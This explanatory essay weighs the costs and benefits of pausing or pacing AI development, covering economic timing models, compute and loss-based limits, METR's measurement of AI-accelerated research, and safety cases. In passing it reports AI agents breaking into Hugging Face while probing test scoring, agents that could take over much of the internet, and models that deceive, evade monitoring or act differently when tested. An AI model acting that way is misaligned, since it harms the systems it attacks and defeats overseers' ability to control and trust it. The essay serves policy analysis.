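Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the strictest limits. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't precisely choose the goals a model acquires in training, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to kill everyone, and that humanity would get no second try. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reports that they want a treaty under which nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

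People who are much less pessimistic can also support a halt. Some argue that even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would justify an indefinite moratorium. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence doesn't depend on any such estimate, only on the belief that proof of safety and public support should come before superintelligence is developed.

In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes enforcing a halt with indefinite caps on the total computation anyone may use to train a neural network and on how fast the network may run. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations, which he thought might be close to the point where models go from matching ordinary people to surpassing them. A model of that kind needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person does, so a cap on speed could stop it from working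 much faster than the people overseeing it.

Aguirre argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without superhuman general-purpose systems. If some benefits do require such systems, humanity can decide to develop them later. This is probably the best argument for a halt, since extinction, unlike a ban, can't be reversed. But some of the people waiting for those benefits will die before the ban ends.

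His limits would also be harder to introduce now than in 2024. No general-purpose model could then outperform top experts in their own fields, but models have since done so in several. A cap near the level of the best 2024 models would require companies to withdraw systems that people use every day, while a cap at today's level would allow some of the abilities he wanted to prevent.

### What delay would cost

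Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe.

The number of those lives lost to a delay would depend on what AI can do for medicine. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, so a year's delay in AI might cause far fewer than 62 million deaths.

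Excessive caution has done harm before. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved.

Delay also has an economic cost. If AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, starting one year later would leave people about 7% poorer in every subsequent year than they would otherwise have been. Gans (2024) points out that economists usually worry that innovation is too slow, because inventors receive only part of the benefit they create. Calls for a pause imply that AI innovation is too fast. They make economic sense if AI companies also would not bear much of the harm they risk causing, and if that unborne harm is larger than the benefits they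 fail to capture.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that measures designed to control a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Their advice to governments, which Narayanan summarizes in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, is to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" rather than focus on the pace of development.

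Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm from AI, whoever causes it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, which include protecting democratic institutions, building the technical skills that defenders need, monitoring risks and funding research on how harm occurs. They criticise the alternative, nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful models.

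Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, for example, the policy has failed. With resilience, an attacker who gets past one defence still faces others. According to a summary by Downes, the essay also objects that extraordinary measures bypass normal government and restrict people who have not caused the harm. But it warns that governments may be forced into such measures if they don't invest heavily in resilience first.

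The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. Hugging Face caught it before OpenAI did, which is how resilience should work, but one of the models responsible had never been released. AI's slow spread through the economy gives little protection against a system that can cause damage before it is released.

Resilience may require fast development. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because Western countries must not slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks. A cap strict enough to rule out models that can break into software would also have prevented Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses such a model for defence.

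### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have tried to compare the gains and dangers in a single calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a yearly rate g but has a yearly chance d of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times as high, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). Society chooses when to switch the AI off and, if it has survived, keeps the higher consumption.

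Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk:

g > d × v

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. Suppose that well-being increases with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Then v rises by g for each year the AI runs, and the AI should run until v + gT equals g/d. Rearranging gives the best running time:

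T = 1/d − v/g

If g is 10% and d is 1%, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. By then, consumption would be 55 times as high, but the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If d is 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so nobody should switch the AI on. The answer falls from 40 years to zero between two risk levels that no forecaster can tell apart. Jones says that both figures are "completely made up".

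The one-in-three gamble also depends on each doubling of wealth adding as much to well-being as the last. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic well-being corresponds to a γ of 1. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. With a yearly risk of 1% and a γ of 2, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 40 years to 4.5. People end up 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the AI should run for only 2.4 years.

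In a second version, Jones treats AI as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, humanity either dies out immediately or enjoys much faster growth, and perhaps longer lives. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
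|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the ceiling doesn't limit their value. With Jones's figures, the future after discounting is worth 50 years of present life if 1% of people die each year, and about 67 years if 0.5% do. Giving up a certain 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile if the risk is below 25%, even if AI makes nobody richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on medicine and hardly at all on growth, unless γ is close to 1.

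In the model from *The AI Dilemma*, waiting does nothing to reduce the danger, so the model can't be used to judge whether a pause would be worthwhile. In Tom Houlden's 2024 extension, safety can improve during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Waiting to learn

People can also learn over time whether a danger exists. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being seriously harmful, with damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using it. If the danger is real, it appears after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched then can't go back. For instance, schools that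 depend on language models might be unable to give them up even after discovering that the models harm students' learning.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The estimated chance falls from 20% at the start to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty. A sector should switch when:

Yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × L

The current chance that the danger is real is μ, and the chance that the danger, if real, appears in a given year is λ, here 5%. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, here 50%, and the total loss to a stuck sector is L.

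If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, about 3% of sectors should have adopted it after twenty years and more than three-quarters after forty. If it adds 1.8 points, only about 30% of sectors should have adopted it after forty years, and full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of a little over 40.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement raises the potential damage. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them. If the potential damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

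Companies in the model adopt too early because they pay for only part of the damage. A social media platform might even profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A tax on using the technology could correct this if each sector paid according to the harm it might cause others. A uniform tax could delay adoption but couldn't change which sectors go first. Regulators could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough.

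The model supports limits on use more strongly than limits on development. In the model, the technology improves and society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors adopt it. If people instead learn mainly by using AI, it would be better to try it early in a few sectors where mistakes are reversible, a possibility that Acemoglu and Lensman leave for later research. And if a system could cause a disaster while still in the laboratory, keeping it out of schools and hospitals wouldn't help.

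### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. An average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase people's expected years of life if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

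where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. If safety research steadily reduces the risk, it may be better to wait, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

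(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. The table below combines results from this formula with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

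| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow safety research is thus a reason to launch at once in many cases, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the model implies that people should launch immediately. Few would agree to this, and even within the model, the result depends on how much people value future years. If they value each year 3% less than the year before, they should wait 29 years.

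Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he counts each extra year as worth somewhat less than the one before. In a version that also includes discounting and a better quality of life, this adjustment lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

Bostrom then adds the idea that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year and 5% or 10% for five years after that. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and building the system quickly matters as much as pausing afterward. If the system is five years away and would carry a 20% risk,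 the best plan in one scenario is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 16 months.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the conclusions depend on unusual assumptions that most people wouldn't notice. Bostrom does state in the subtitle that the paper concerns existing people, and he warns that it doesn't justify any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent.

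### Whose welfare counts?

The three models disagree partly because they measure different things.

| | Jones | Acemoglu and Lensman | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Present and future people, with later years discounted | A single household that represents the whole economy | People alive now |
| What their welfare consists of | Consumption and length of life | Output minus damage | Length and quality of life |
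| Main danger | Extinction | Harmful uses that some sectors can't abandon | The death of everyone alive |
| What waiting achieves | Nothing | Evidence about the danger | Lower risk |

Jones found that whether concern for future generations calls for more caution depends on what AI does for them. When he gave the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ at 2). If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because longer lives would benefit every later generation and make the population larger. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

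These figures hold only if humanity must launch now or never. If it can launch later at a lower risk, future people would lose only a tiny part of a future that might last for millions of years to a century's delay, and even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would outweigh that loss. Bostrom made much the same argument in 2003. His 2026 paper doesn't analyse future generations' interests, so he can favour haste there without contradicting his earlier view.

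The interests of living people also conflict. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour speed. But this assumes they would receive the new treatments, and many poor people still lack medicines that have existed for decades.

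Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider extinction far worse, since it would also end every culture and family line. On that view, the acceptable level of risk is lower than Jones's figures.

### What would people do with the extra time?

The value of a delay therefore depends on what happens during it. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying those dangers in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models display such behaviour, so researchers can examine its causes and test remedies. He thinks an extra year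 or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

This fits Bostrom's view that time is most useful when researchers have the relevant system to study. Under the less optimistic of his main assumptions, the first 16 months of a pause would cut the risk almost in half, while the next five years would remove less than a quarter of what remained. These numbers are guesses, though, and today's models may differ in important ways from the ones that would pose the greatest danger. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a very long delay, would presumably consider two years far too short.

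Amodei's argument is also weaker as a criticism of the 2023 pause letter than it first appears. The letter asked for time to write shared safety protocols, which people could have done without dangerous models to study. Governments could also have begun training inspectors or agreeing on standards then. Amodei now gives public deliberation as a second use for the extra time, and that too could have started in 2023.

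One objection on Grace's list of arguments against slowing down is that safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close as possible and then stop. But they may not know how close they are, and the last steps could be quick if AI systems are doing much of the research. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September 2026 essay, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over much of the internet. A plan to stop at the last moment leaves little room for error in such a forecast.

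Bostrom warns that if a pause comes before the danger is visible, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. A short pause could also become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, waiting a little longer may seem safer, even if the total delay is more than anyone would have chosen at the start.

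Another objection to a pause is that chips and better algorithms would accumulate during it. If developers stopped training frontier models for two years while chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, they could then train a model with about 20 times as much effective compute for the same money. That model would be no more powerful than if they had never paused, but they would reach it in a single step, without having studied the models in between or given society a chance to adapt to them.

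The size of that step would depend on what the pause covers. If it also stopped research on algorithms, the factor would be about 2 instead of 20. Chipmakers might make fewer chips if their customers couldn't use them for years, and regulators could require developers to scale up gradually afterwards.

A slower pace avoids most of this problem, because developers keep building and studying intermediate models. Amodei's plan, which begins with placing outside evaluators in the companies and ends with international agreements, aims for this kind of slowdown. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, halving the pace would return it to about what it was in 2024 and 2025, when AI was still advancing substantially. Halving it would add the two years that Amodei hopes for if critical capabilities are two years away at the current pace, but only six months if they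 are six months away.

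## What can be limited short of a halt, and how is it measured?

Anyone who wants to halve the pace of AI development, or hold it at some level, needs a quantity that people can measure and agree on. Policies that limit development without halting it differ most in which quantity they use.

| What the rule limits | What someone must measure | When it applies | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
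| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Before and during training | Better methods get more ability from the same compute |
| Measured capability | How well a model predicts text, or how it scores on tests | During pretraining for prediction, after training for tests | Companies train for the measure, or tests miss an ability |
| Speed of improvement | Yearly change in a capability measure | When a company plans a model far above its last one | The answer depends on the choice of models and tests |
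| AI-run AI research | How much of the research AI does, or how much it speeds research up | Continuously, inside the company | Only the company has the data |
| Internal use | What a model can reach and do on the company's computers | Before staff start to use it | Outsiders may not know the model exists |
| Public release | Test results and safeguards | Before launch | Harm can happen before launch |

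Limits on release are the most familiar, but they apply only at the last stage of a model's development. OpenAI's research prototype was never put on sale, yet it helped to break into Hugging Face. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed three unreleased models from August, September and November. The newest is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that covered only release would not yet apply to any of the three.

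### Counting operations

Compute is the easiest of these quantities to count. A rule of thumb from the 2020 study of scaling laws by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gives the total for pretraining:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

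A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 50,000 chips would finish in about 70 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could check the company's figure for total operations. The company can also calculate this total before training, so a compute cap can apply before a dangerous model exists.

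The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.5% of the figure above.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute cap over time. Genewein and colleagues estimated that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. A regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower the cap by about two-thirds every year.

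That estimate is an average over a decade, and it may be too low for 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. The most likely alternative explanation is better methods. If algorithms now make two years' progress in one, the yearly factor is 9 rather than 3, and the cap would have to fall by almost 90% a year.

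A fixed cap on training compute might achieve little. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, 机器之心 reported. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A cap at 10²⁶, the figure that California's law uses to define a frontier model, would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

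Compute caps are also harder to apply to the stages after pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to better AI, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model calculates for longer before it answers. A cap could include the operations used in reinforcement learning, but not the calculations a model does each time someone uses it. Aguirre's proposed limit on how fast a model may run would cover that use, but inspectors would then have to watch every data centre that runs a powerful model as well as the few that train one.

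### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting pretraining by the loss a model reaches instead of the resources it uses. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 1.39 for 25%. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a long text.

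In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, better prediction is the main trend to watch. He published OpenAI's results on code from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The probability a model typically gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

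Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to adopt common limits on their models, based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they understand their models better and have better tools for watching them. One such tool would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki gives no level or date for the first limit.

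Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit stays effective without annual revision, because loss falls when algorithms improve. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks whatever their size, provided they shared the same training data, tokenization and architecture. Developers can also check the loss during training and stop before they reach the limit.

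Choosing the level would be hard. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) records Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone in 2023 could have known that a loss of 0.76 was better than 0.91 without knowing that a model at 0.76 would produce new mathematics.

The speed of recent progress makes the choice urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which is little time to develop the monitoring tools that Pachocki wants in place first.

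The acceleration could be partly an illusion. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the way OpenAI measured loss produced the curve's shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explains such a large change, though he accepts that it might. He also passes on a concern that the figures may not account for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

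The same data could support a limit on speed. Suppose a rule let each company's loss fall by no more than 0.05 a year. Going by the trend, this rule would not have slowed OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, but it would have cut the 2026 pace by about two-thirds. A limit set at a fixed level would let developers advance at any speed until they reached it, then make them wait.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He wants these measures to help prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three objections to basing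 a limit on it.

His most concrete objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. To show how much this misses, he compared loss with a capability index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
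|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with no visible difference in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four but scored 12 points less than o3. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

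OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training. GPT-4.5 was the exception, because it was a larger model. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the advances that followed.

Kaplan also objects that companies can change the number without changing what their models can do, by altering the mix of training material or the format of the test. For example, a company could leave most of the code in its training data for a later stage of training. The base model would then predict code badly and appear safely below the limit, even though the finished product wrote code well.

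Honest companies would also have trouble comparing results. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a 25% chance, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word in two and gives the first half a 25% chance and the second a 100% chance. It predicts the word equally well, but its average loss per token is 0.69. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character, but differences in training data are harder to correct for. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the training data and the way a model splits text determine how its loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on others and on practical tasks. Two models of quite different ability might therefore get the same result on a shared test.

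Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet agreed on a shared test. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company a common limit would stop first. Each company has a commercial reason to prefer a measure that would stop the other.

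Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model can earn rewards by exploiting the scoring, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored. This is a good reason not to adopt a rule that encourages more reinforcement learning without limiting what it produces, although it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the agents' behaviour.

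All three objections are much stronger against a limit on loss alone than against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes "other measurements". Kaplan would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. The two plans would fit together reasonably well, since loss could be an early check during pretraining and the other measures could apply once reinforcement learning had produced a model that people can test.

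### What a capability score can hide

A capability index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but it reduces many abilities to one number. On Epoch AI's version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software tests alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A limit of 165 on the overall score would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable, even though Fable was better at software engineering, which is probably more useful than mathematics for automating AI research.

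Regulators could instead set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. OpenAI already does this in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Before it published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI checked that the model stayed below its "High" threshold in all three areas. It then trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version stayed below the threshold. These tests are especially important for published weights because the company can't take them back.

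Passing such a test shows only that the testers did not find an ability, and a later user with better tools or more computing time may find it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that matter most to recursive self-improvement are becoming harder to measure. Once models can do nearly every task in a test, for instance, their scores no longer show how far they have improved. Evaluators then need longer and harder tasks, which cost more to write and take days for skilled people to attempt so that their results can be compared with the models'.

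### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

A limit could target recursive self-improvement directly by restricting how much AI contributes to building its successors. METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress was about twice as fast as before, shows what measuring that contribution would involve.

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

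METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than other companies' models are.

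METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. A strict limit on AI-run research would then undo most of the acceleration but would not slow the company below its old pace. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

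Another possible explanation for the speed-up is a one-off benefit from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic may have got later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not good enough then to be the cause. Anthropic's progress shows no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

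METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so this explanation may well be right for that period. It is less clear that it explains 2026. The cause matters for policy because, if it was a new training method, limiting the use of AI in research would slow Anthropic much less than we would expect from METR's 80% figure. A limit on the speed of improvement would work the same way under either explanation.

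Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

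Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing the details might speed up the whole industry. But the public can't check the measure that bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. An earlier case shows what the public can miss. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just under 2 and called that more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

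In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. With estimates this uncertain, a limit triggered by a doubling of speed might or might not apply, depending on which models and tests an evaluator included. A regulator could avoid some of this argument by acting on the upper end of the range, so that a company would need better evidence to continue.

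### Anthropic's own measures of pace

Recording what AI systems do inside a company is simpler than estimating how much faster they make it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, dates the proposal to 17 September 2026. The proposal includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, which embedded evaluators are to monitor in future.

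The share of work that AI performs is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project now takes 55 hours, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, the project would be at most twice as fast unless AI also sped up the other half.

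Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate research speed from Anthropic's code output, but notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Surveying staff does not work much better. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it found that the company's survey of its own researchers provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

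A limit on the share of work that AI does could also encourage superficial review. If a rule required people to make a certain proportion of decisions, a company could comply by having them approve work they had no time to read. Human review was already a bottleneck at Anthropic in June.

Measures of oversight are a better basis for a limit because they concern whether anyone would notice a problem. Regulators could let a company run as much AI research as it could show that people were properly supervising, and could raise that amount as monitoring improved. Data on compute would help to catch cheating, since outsiders can count chips more easily than ideas. If a company claimed to have slowed its research while giving it more and more chips, it would need to explain why.

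### Safety cases

None of these numbers can prove that a model is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

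The argument starts with a specific claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe if engineers use it on the company's own computers. The company can try to show that the model lacks the ability to cause one, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Lack of ability is usually the easiest to show, but that argument will stop working as models improve. Showing that safeguards would hold is harder, because a capable model may find weaknesses that the testers missed. Showing that a model would not try is harder still if the model can recognise a test and change its behaviour during it.

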